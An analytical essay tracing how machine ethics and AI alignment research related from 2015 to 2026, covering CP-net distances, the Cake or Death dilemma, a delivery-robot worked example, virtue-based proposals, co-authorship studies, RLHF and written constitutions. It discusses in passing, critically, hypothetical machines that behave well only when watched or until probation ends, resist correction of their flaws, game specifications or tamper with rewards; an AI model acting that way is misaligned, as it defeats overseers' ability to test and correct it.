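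Hard constraints, which an action either meets or breaks, suit theories of duty. An action is impermissible if it breaks a constraint, permissible if it is one of several that meet them all, and obligatory if it is the only one that does. Weighted constraints assign a penalty to each violation and add up the penalties, which suits utilitarianism. For theories that rank options without numbers, they suggested CP-nets, which are sets of conditional preferences such as "if there is meat, I prefer red wine to white".

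The economist Amartya Sen had argued that morality requires a ranking of preferences themselves. Loreggia and colleagues proposed to build such a ranking by measuring how far each person's CP-net is from a "moral CP-net". *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) based this measure on the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that two complete rankings put in opposite orders.

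A driver who can go fast or slowly, either past a school or by a bypass, has four options:

| Rank | Driver's preference | Ethical order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast past the school | Fast on the bypass |
| 2 | Fast on the bypass | Slowly on the bypass |
| 3 | Slowly on the bypass | Slowly past the school |
| 4 | Slowly past the school | Fast past the school |

There are six pairs of options. The two rankings disagree on the three pairs that include driving fast past the school, so the distance is 3/6, or 0.5.

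In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe how a machine would use this distance. If the distance is below a threshold, the machine follows the driver's preferences. If not, it goes down the driver's list until it finds an option close enough to the ethical order. With a threshold of 0.4, it would reject the driver's first choice and could accept the second, which is to drive fast on the bypass.

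One weakness of this procedure is that two rankings can be close overall and still disagree seriously. Suppose a preference ranking and an ethical ranking of 100 options are identical, except that the first option in the preference ranking is last in the ethical one. They disagree on only 99 of 4,950 pairs, a distance of 0.02, but a machine following the preferences would choose the ethically worst option. CP-nets cannot represent every ranking, which rules out some extreme cases, but it would be safer to check the chosen option as well as the distance.

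Calculating the exact distance also takes too long. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million options and 550 billion pairs, so Loreggia and colleagues developed two approximations that avoid listing them. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable report that following the ethical order did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions by the user's own standards. The test could not show whether the ethical order was right, because the researchers supplied it.

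The organisers of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, put that paper in a session called "value alignment". According to AIES's *Sessions (Preliminary)*, the session had four papers, including Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", which is about the Berkeley team's game. The speakers had ten minutes each and then shared a 20-minute panel.

Rossi and Mattei also describe a system that learns its limits from examples. Parents mark films that their children may or may not watch, and the system learns one policy from these examples and another from the children's ratings. Its designers set how much each policy counts. Ritesh Noothigattu and others extended the method to decisions with several steps, and used IRL to infer the limits from demonstrations. They were clearly using a central tool of value alignment to give a machine moral constraints.

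### Cake or death

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), by the Brown University computer scientists Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, came closest to being a joint paper, although none of the three belonged to the group that founded either field. It takes one of its two test problems from each field. "Cake or Death" comes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Oxford. "Burning Room", in which a robot must decide whether to risk itself to save an object from a fire, extends a problem by Gordon Briggs and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz.

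In Cake or Death, a machine assigns equal probability to baking cakes being right and to killing people being right. It can bake one cake, kill three people or ask a companion who knows which is right. Baking scores 1 point if baking is right, killing scores 3 if killing is right, and the wrong choice scores 0.

Armstrong had studied machines that maximise a mixture of the possible moral theories, weighted by how likely each is. In one example, a machine can bake, kill three people, or first ask which is right. Its present mixture values baking at 0.5 and killing at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking or killing. If it judges these outcomes by its present mixture, asking is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1. That is less than 1.5, so it kills three people rather than risk learning that killing is wrong.

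Abel and colleagues avoid this by treating the right theory as a fixed but hidden fact about the world. The machine then expects to hear "kill" only if killing really is right:

- Bake at once: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5
- Kill at once: ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then act on the answer: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

The machine asks, which is the sensible choice, but its expected reward for asking is only 0.5 higher than for killing without asking. If asking reduced its reward by more than that, it would kill without asking. It would do the same if it discounted the reward that follows an answer to less than three quarters of its value, since 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Abel and colleagues considered it an advantage that such a machine avoids learning in ways that lose it too much reward, because it would not carry out horrible experiments to find out whether they are wrong, but in this case the same property makes the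 machine more dangerous.

A penalty for wrongful killing would solve the problem, but someone has to choose its size. With a penalty of 10 for killing when baking is right, killing at once would have an expected value of ½ × 3 − ½ × 10 = −3.5, and the machine would bake rather than kill even if it could not ask. Abel and colleagues criticised the Andersons' MedEthEx because people had to specify its duties in advance, but their own method still needs people to write down the possible moral theories and how much each outcome matters.

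They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the machine can't see part of the situation, so it acts on probabilities and updates them as it observes more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game also reduces to a POMDP, with θ as a hidden part of the state. The two models are therefore very close, differing mainly in the human's role. Berkeley's human chooses how to teach, while Armstrong's companion only answers questions.

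The Berkeley team interprets the hidden quantity as what the human wants, while Abel and colleagues interpret it as the true ethical utility function. The mathematics is the same under either interpretation. In Burning Room, the robot asks whether the human cares more about the object or the robot, and uses the answer to determine what is ethical. A machine ethicist would want to know what should happen if the human's answer is wrong.

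### Who cited whom

| Work | Formal tool | Test | Machine or robot ethics cited | AI safety cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Bayesian inference about biased planners | Experiments with people | None | None |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Two-player game | Simulated robot | None | Bostrom |
| Abel and colleagues | POMDP | Two invented dilemmas | The Andersons, Bringsjord, Guarini, Scheutz | Armstrong, Bostrom, Dewey |
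| Conitzer and colleagues | Game theory, machine learning | None | The Andersons, Guarini, Moor, Wallach and Allen | Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
| Loreggia and colleagues | Constraints, CP-nets | None | Allen | None |
| Rossi and Mattei | CP-nets, learned limits | Summary of earlier work | The Andersons, Wallach and Allen | The priorities document, DeepMind's safety tests |

The two value alignment papers cited no work on machine ethics. Evans and colleagues drew on economics, cognitive science and machine learning, and cited no work on AI safety either. Papers on moral decisions cited the other field, AI safety, more often, but not always for its ideas about safety. For instance, Conitzer's team cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky, together with the Andersons, on the importance of explaining why an action is right.

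Rossi and Mattei used more of the safety literature. They used cases of "specification gaming", in which a program meets its stated goal in a way nobody wanted, to argue that machines need ethical limits. For example, a sorting program might always return an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted. They also discussed value alignment as one popular principle within machine ethics, whereas the priorities document had presented value learning as an alternative to machine ethics.

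Abel and colleagues engaged most fully with both machine ethics and AI safety. They objected that Guarini's neural network could not explain its judgements. They also answered Bostrom's worry that a reinforcement learner would tamper with its reward signal, arguing that a machine that knows its reward function judges its plans by that function and so gains nothing by changing the signal. Even so, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* later listed their paper among the work of the machine ethics community.

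### A delivery robot

A delivery robot meets a pedestrian on a narrow path. It can wait four minutes for her to clear the path, or squeeze past immediately with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring her.

A rule-based robot could use the method in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), which ranks actions by duty scores, as the Andersons' reminder robot does. Suppose waiting scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for punctuality, and squeezing past scores the reverse. Subtracting the scores for squeezing past from those for waiting gives a harm gap of +2 and a punctuality gap of −2. The robot waits if it has learned from ethicists' verdicts to prefer an action whose harm gap is at least 1 and whose punctuality gap is at least −3.

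A preference-learning robot could watch human couriers instead. Suppose they wait in 80 of 100 such meetings. Let each minute of delay cost 1, let an injury cost *w*, and set α to 1. Then

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − *w*/10,000)) = 0.8,

so *w*/10,000 = 4 + ln 4 ≈ 5.39. To the couriers, an injury seems to be as bad as 53,900 minutes of delay, or about 37 days. Squeezing past has an expected cost of 5.39 minutes, which is more than four, so this robot waits too.

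Small changes make the two robots choose differently. The table assumes that the rule-based robot's designers give the same score to any risk of injury and to any delay of up to ten minutes.

| Delay | Risk of injury | Couriers who wait | Rule-based robot | Preference learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 80 of 100 | Waits | Waits |
| 6 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 80 of 100 | Waits | Squeezes past |
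| 4 minutes | 1 in 10 million | 80 of 100 | Waits | Squeezes past |
| 4 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 20 of 100 | Waits | Squeezes past |

With a risk of 1 in 10 million, the preference learner seems to have the better answer. People accept risks of that size all the time, and the rule-based robot waits only because its scores are too coarse. The last case is more troubling because the robot would copy the couriers whether they are careless or their employer pays them by the parcel. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) proposes to make machines more ethical by combining their policies with human ones. It assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, and the hurried couriers do not fit that assumption.

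Evans's method might help. A delayed courier loses time now, while the consequences of an injury mostly come later. If the couriers count later consequences at half their value, their behaviour implies an expected loss of 5.23 minutes from squeezing past, compared with 2.61 minutes if they don't have that bias. The robot should wait if they have the bias and squeeze past if they don't. It cannot tell which is true from this one kind of meeting, so it would need to see the couriers in other situations.

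The robot could also ask which explanation is right. If it considers both equally likely, its average estimate is 3.92 minutes, and it squeezes past. If it knew the answer, it would wait in one case and squeeze past in the other, for an average loss of about 3.31 minutes. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 37 seconds. But the question would be about the couriers' values, and nobody has observed or consulted the pedestrian, who bears the risk. The rule-based robot has a similar problem, because its rule came from ethicists.

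A vote could include the pedestrian, but if she, the sender and the recipient each had one vote, she might lose two to one. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) built a voting system for self-driving cars using the preferences of 1.3 million people. With so many voters, the result no longer depends on three people's interests, but it still reflects what the voters prefer, which may be unfair to pedestrians. Rossi and Mattei left open the question of who should decide the ethical limits, and wanted social scientists, consumer groups and the people affected to help answer it.

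## How far the fields had merged by 2026

### Wallach's verdict in 2019

In November 2019, a year and a half after the last of Wallach's workshops, Lucas Perry told him on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that machine ethics and AI alignment seemed like different projects. "They are very different projects," Wallach replied. He thought the open question was whether they would converge.

Wallach saw some signs that the fields were merging. Safety researchers had started by imagining a very intelligent system and asking how to align it, but their experiments had to use the machines that existed. He called these experiments "in effect" machine ethics experiments, or at least ones that ran into difficulties machine ethicists had already described. In his view, before a machine can weigh people's preferences, somebody has to work out how it should recognise a preference or norm and apply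 it in different contexts.

The experiments of 2015–2018 support his claim about scale more than his claim about subject matter. The Berkeley team's robot had to find out whether someone preferred paperclips to staples, a task about as limited as MedEthEx's ranking of two actions. Nothing moral depends on the answer, so this was not machine ethics by the Andersons' definition.

Perry then suggested that successful alignment would include machine ethics. He imagined a system that wants to help people and learns their preferences from books, films, observation and conversation. It would learn moral theories too, because people care about them. Wallach agreed, but said that to get such a system, researchers would first have to go through the stages that machine ethicists had been describing. Perry had also assumed that the system already wanted to help, which is the part that safety researchers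 find hardest to achieve. Understanding people's moral beliefs isn't enough to make a system want to help them, since a confidence trickster can understand his victims' beliefs very well and still cheat them.

When Perry asked Wallach for examples of his own field, machine ethics, in use, Wallach answered that there "really isn't much". He said the same of alignment methods that learn values from the bottom up. He expected each field to absorb the other's lessons. He said the fields' names mattered little to him as long as people talked to each other and dropped the arrogance he sometimes saw on both sides.

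### Virtue as an alternative to value alignment

Wallach also doubted that mathematical methods alone would produce machines people could trust. He developed this view with the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had contributed to his workshops' final report. In *Moral machines: From value alignment to embodied virtue*, Wallach and Vallor (2020) object that value alignment relies on concepts that suit computers, such as utility functions, goals and preferences, but have no ethical significance in themselves. A torturer has preferences, for example, and a utility function can rank outcomes by how much suffering they contain. They conclude that people can be assured of the safety of a superintelligent or even human-level machine only if it has something like virtue or moral character. They recommend this to AI safety researchers as a better long-term goal than value alignment.

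A virtue is a lasting disposition, so a single true statement does not make a person honest. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, explain compassion in a machine as a set of facts about what it would do across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Virtue is attractive as a goal for very capable systems because a disposition is supposed to carry over to situations that designers did not foresee, which is where the danger lies.

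*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) contains an earlier, more concrete version of the proposal. A machine with the virtue of temperance would not want an excess of anything, including its own improvement, so it would not turn itself into a dangerous superintelligence. It would not want to give up its temperance either, because virtues are part of character. The machine would acquire virtues as people do, by imitating good examples.

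The weak point is the claim that the machine would hold on to its virtues. If training goes slightly wrong, the machine might learn to be temperate about electricity and money but not about influence over people. If it then resists changes to its character, its designers will have trouble correcting this flaw. Imitation also has the problem of the hurried couriers, because somebody must choose the examples and the machine sees only their behaviour.

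Alignment researchers can grant Wallach and Vallor's point that preferences and utility functions have no moral content, but deny that they need any, since they are tools for describing a system and predicting what it will do. Whatever people want from a machine, including honesty, they still have to train it in and check that the training worked. A machine that is honest only when it thinks somebody might check will give the same answers in every test as an honest machine, if it can recognise tests. Naming honesty as the goal does not help researchers tell the two apart, so virtue describes success without providing a way to achieve it. This seems to be the strongest reply, though Wallach and Vallor could still answer that the choice of goal matters, because researchers who aim at preferences may carefully verify the wrong thing.

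Another possible reply is that a utility function can describe any agent, including a virtuous one. Let *h* be a complete history of what a machine does, and let *U*(*h*) be 1 if a virtuous agent would have taken every action in it and 0 otherwise. A machine that maximises *U* behaves virtuously. This is correct but unhelpful, because nobody can write down *U* without knowing what a virtuous agent would do in every case.

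If telling one lie today would prevent five lies tomorrow, an agent that maximises the number of honest acts would tell the lie, but an honest person usually would not. *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, bases its case for virtue on this kind of difference. It recommends a form of rationality in which an agent promotes a practice only through actions that are good by the practice's own standards. It says many puzzles about alignment come from assuming that advanced AI will be an optimiser that accepts any means to a higher total. That may be right, but whether training will produce virtuous agents is a separate, empirical question.

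Wallach also told Perry that he was highly sceptical of machines coming close to embodied understanding within a hundred years. If virtue requires such understanding, the argument he made with Vallor is a reason not to build superintelligent machines at all, and it gives researchers little to work on. The phrase "something like virtue" leaves room for a less demanding standard, but then the choice of standard matters a great deal. Neither he nor Vallor thought existing moral philosophy could simply supply one. Wallach said in a Carnegie Council podcast (2022) that both had expressed concern that ethical philosophy is inadequate for the problems AI poses.

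### Overviews and their references

Surveys written for newcomers show what each field has taken from the other. Alan Winfield and colleagues opened a 2019 special issue on machine ethics with a survey whose 55 references include no technical work on alignment and nothing from the literature on superintelligence. The closest is a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others on malicious uses of AI, and the text mentions FLI's Asilomar principles for beneficial AI in passing. Winfield had argued in 2014 that people were giving the singularity too much weight, so the omission may reflect his opinion as much as his field's. He and his co-authors saw a "huge gulf" between the explicit ethical agents of the time and full ethical agents, which they thought would almost certainly need artificial general intelligence.

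They did raise problems that safety researchers would recognise. One paper in their issue, by Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller, lists four risks of building ethical machines:

- the machines could fail, or somebody could turn them into unethical ones;
- they could marginalise other value systems;
- people could create machines that deserve moral consideration themselves;
- people who leave moral decisions to machines could lose some of their own moral agency.

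Weller had held one of FLI's 2015 grants, so at least one connection to that programme remained. Winfield and colleagues also proposed a probationary period, during which a panel would review every ethical decision a machine made, with normal monitoring to follow. This is sensible for a care robot, but it would fail with a machine clever enough to behave well until its probation ended, a possibility that Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton had raised ten years earlier.

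Gabriel and Ghazavi's 2021 overview of alignment borrows more from machine ethics. It introduces the methods of value alignment with Wallach and Allen's distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches, and classifies inverse reinforcement learning as bottom-up. The overview thus treats value learning as one of the approaches machine ethicists had already identified, whereas the 2015 priorities document had presented it as an alternative to machine ethics.

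Gabriel and Ghazavi use the map to explain what is wrong with each approach. Top-down designers must either rely on their own moral beliefs, which may be mistaken, or find principles the public accepts, which is difficult. Engineers have tended to choose versions of utilitarianism, which suits systems that maximise a number. Bottom-up designers have to choose the data instead. Gabriel and Ghazavi's example is the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save. Participants in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people with higher status, a view that is hard to defend even though many people hold it.

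Gabriel and Ghazavi take a classification from machine ethics but draw their solutions from AI safety. They describe agents that remain uncertain about their true goal and so consult people, methods that limit side effects, and debates between two AI systems with a human judge. By the test of mutual citation this is borrowing, but in a new direction, since the value alignment papers of 2015–2018 had cited no machine ethics.

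Gabriel and Ghazavi also differ from most machine ethicists on whose values to use. People hold many reasonable moral views, and evidence will not persuade everyone of one theory, so the two want principles that people with different views could all endorse. They think aligning a machine with one user's instructions, intentions or preferences is at most a step towards this, because any of these may be misinformed or unethical.

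In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (June 2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik found that researchers often used the two names interchangeably. The main contrast they draw is that machine ethicists try to build moral theories into machines, whereas alignment researchers look for values that people share and take their ideas from political philosophy and the social sciences. They locate the overlap in "ethicality", which a large survey of alignment by Jiaming Ji and colleagues lists as one of four objectives, along with robustness, interpretability and controllability. They call the connection between ethics and alignment research "rather weak".

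Marija Slavkovik has worked on machine ethics since at least 2016, and the paper's references also place it mainly in that field. By a rough count, 28 of the 45 are to machine ethics and nine are to alignment, which is still far more alignment references than Winfield and colleagues had.

### Studies of co-authorship and engagement

Two larger studies measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics were. Their results need careful reading because AI ethics is much wider than machine ethics. Winfield and colleagues point out that by far the larger part of AI ethics is about how people should behave when they design and use AI. A paper on bias in mortgage software belongs to that part. Papers like that fill the conferences that both studies sampled, so a gap between safety and fairness research could exist even if machine ethics and safety had merged completely.

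| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | 3,555 papers, 1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety, to July 2025 |
| What they measured | Who wrote papers with whom | How far each paper discusses the other field |
| Main result | 83.1% of collaborations were within one field | 95.4% of papers barely engaged with the other field |

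Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. They classed only 9.5 per cent as mixed, meaning that a paper matched keywords from both lists.

Researchers with at least two papers showed a large preference for collaborators in their own field. Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. These rates imply about 77 collaborations within ethics and 36 between the fields for every 100 within safety, so about 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within a field. If the same people had kept the same number of collaborations but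 ignored their partners' fields, the figure would have been about 51 per cent.

But the calculation allows for only two groups, although 51 per cent of these authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each to one side. If they left them out, the figure excludes the people most likely to collaborate with both sides.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the fields depends on a few people is weaker than it looks. The abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, because a few people in the network have very many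 co-authors, whatever their subject. A better measure is the share of safety–ethics pairs that a chain of five collaborations can connect. That share is 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random, so the fields are modestly further apart than they would be by chance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of ethics and safety papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and the safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Papers counted as disengaged if both scores were below 3.

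Only 163 papers referred to the other field. In 72 of them the authors placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much argument, in 59 they tried to connect them critically, and in 32 they attacked the other field's approach. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack it.

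The two researchers also scored 272 of the papers by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check on the model.

The word "disengagement" may also mislead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they count any paper that leaves out the other field, and someone who studies mortgage software may have no reason to discuss superintelligence. Neither study has figures from before 2018, so neither can show whether the contact between the fields in 2015 grew or faded.

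Moral reasoning, which bears on machine ethics, is the subject of 31 per cent of the 59 papers that connect the fields, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. Work on learning rewards is also more common among the connecting papers, at 25 per cent compared with 10. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields meet most directly on value alignment. Typically, researchers use a safety method to address an ethical question, such as whose values a system should adopt. Sharing problems and methods in this way would count as merger, but only 18 of the more than 3,500 papers both connect the fields and concern moral reasoning.

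Researchers who agree on the topic still disagree about the term "value alignment". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an "overloaded notion", and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, saying that the phrase has no agreed meaning. The paper also criticises alignment researchers for concentrating on mathematical objectives, as Wallach and Vallor had, but for a more political reason. It argues that many harms follow from developers' ordinary decisions about design, data and release, and that treating misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps those developers avoid responsibility.

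### Moral judgement in language models

Language models changed what researchers from either field could attempt. MedEthEx could not work until an expert had scored each action on each duty. A language model is trained on a large amount of human writing, and can usually identify from a plain description that a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds is exercising his autonomy. This ability is close to the first half of the system Perry imagined. Researchers reached it without most of the stages Wallach had expected, because they did not first have to define a preference or a norm for the machine.

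Researchers soon began to test and train this ability. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues released the ETHICS dataset, with questions on justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Several of these are theories that top-down machine ethicists had tried to program. A year later Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a model that predicts how people in the United States would judge a described action. It uses the same method as Marcello Guarini's 2006 neural networks, on a far larger scale.

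Vishwanath and Slavkovik give Delphi as an example of work that its creators present as both machine ethics and alignment. They also report that Lamberti, Bombaerts and IJsselsteijn criticised Delphi's creators for claiming to rely on John Rawls's theory of justice while leaving out what he meant by justice.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023, which Hendrycks co-wrote, tests how an agent behaves rather than how well it predicts what people would call wrong. The agent plays text-based games in which it can often gain more reward by behaving badly, and the benchmark measures how much harm it does to others and how much power it seeks. Harm to others is a standard concern of moral philosophy, while the concern about power-seeking comes from Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments about instrumental goals, so the benchmark combines a concern from each field. Vishwanath and Slavkovik report that it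 met much the same objection as Delphi, that its creators had not justified their definitions philosophically.

The most widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from AI safety and machine learning. People compare two answers from a model, and a second model learns a reward *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual version,

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

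Developers then train the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe the result as an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for principles that people with different outlooks can all accept for their own reasons. The arithmetic suggests something closer to a majority vote. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to a moral question and 40 per cent prefer B. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best trained model gives A with probability

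1 / (1 + exp(−0.41/0.1)) ≈ 0.98.

The option that 60 per cent of people preferred now makes up 98 per cent of the answers, and the people who preferred B have not endorsed this result. Some of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as confrontational question this attempt to combine contested values into a single target.

It is also harder to tell whether such a model is morally competent than it was with the early systems. The Andersons' rule had four clauses that anyone could read, and the dilemma had 18 possible cases. A language model has no readable rule or comparable list of cases. It may give the right verdict on the religious patient because it recognises an informed refusal, or because its training text included many similar discussions. A tester could separate the two explanations by changing the details. The verdict should change if the patient's belief about the drug turns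 out to be false, but not if only his name or the wording changes. Vishwanath and Slavkovik accept that modern systems have a degree of what Wallach and Allen called functional morality. But they expect an ethical machine to deliberate, learn from its past decisions and explain itself, and they judge that current systems, especially the large ones, fall short.

### Written constitutions

Developers have also returned to stated principles. Since 2022 Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with a written document it calls a constitution. In the original method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, so people have to label fewer answers. The January 2026 constitution is much longer. It mostly explains the values and character Anthropic hopes Claude will have, and it favours good judgement over rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions.

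This is a hybrid approach in Wallach and Allen's classification, because the principles are written down and the model learns to apply them through training. The interest in character is close to what Wallach and Vallor asked for in 2020, but the resemblance does not show that Anthropic took the idea from them. Anthropic could have arrived at the same approach simply because its product answers millions of personal questions, and the company has to decide how the product should respond to a patient who wants to stop his medication. The citation test is also of little use here, because a constitution is not a research paper.

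One feature of the document clearly comes from AI safety. For the present stage of AI development, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over acting on its broader ethical judgement, because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wrote about this property, corrigibility, in 2015. It deals with the temperate machine that guards a flaw in its own character. The drawback is that if a model's values were better than its overseers', the same priority would lead it to accept their mistakes.
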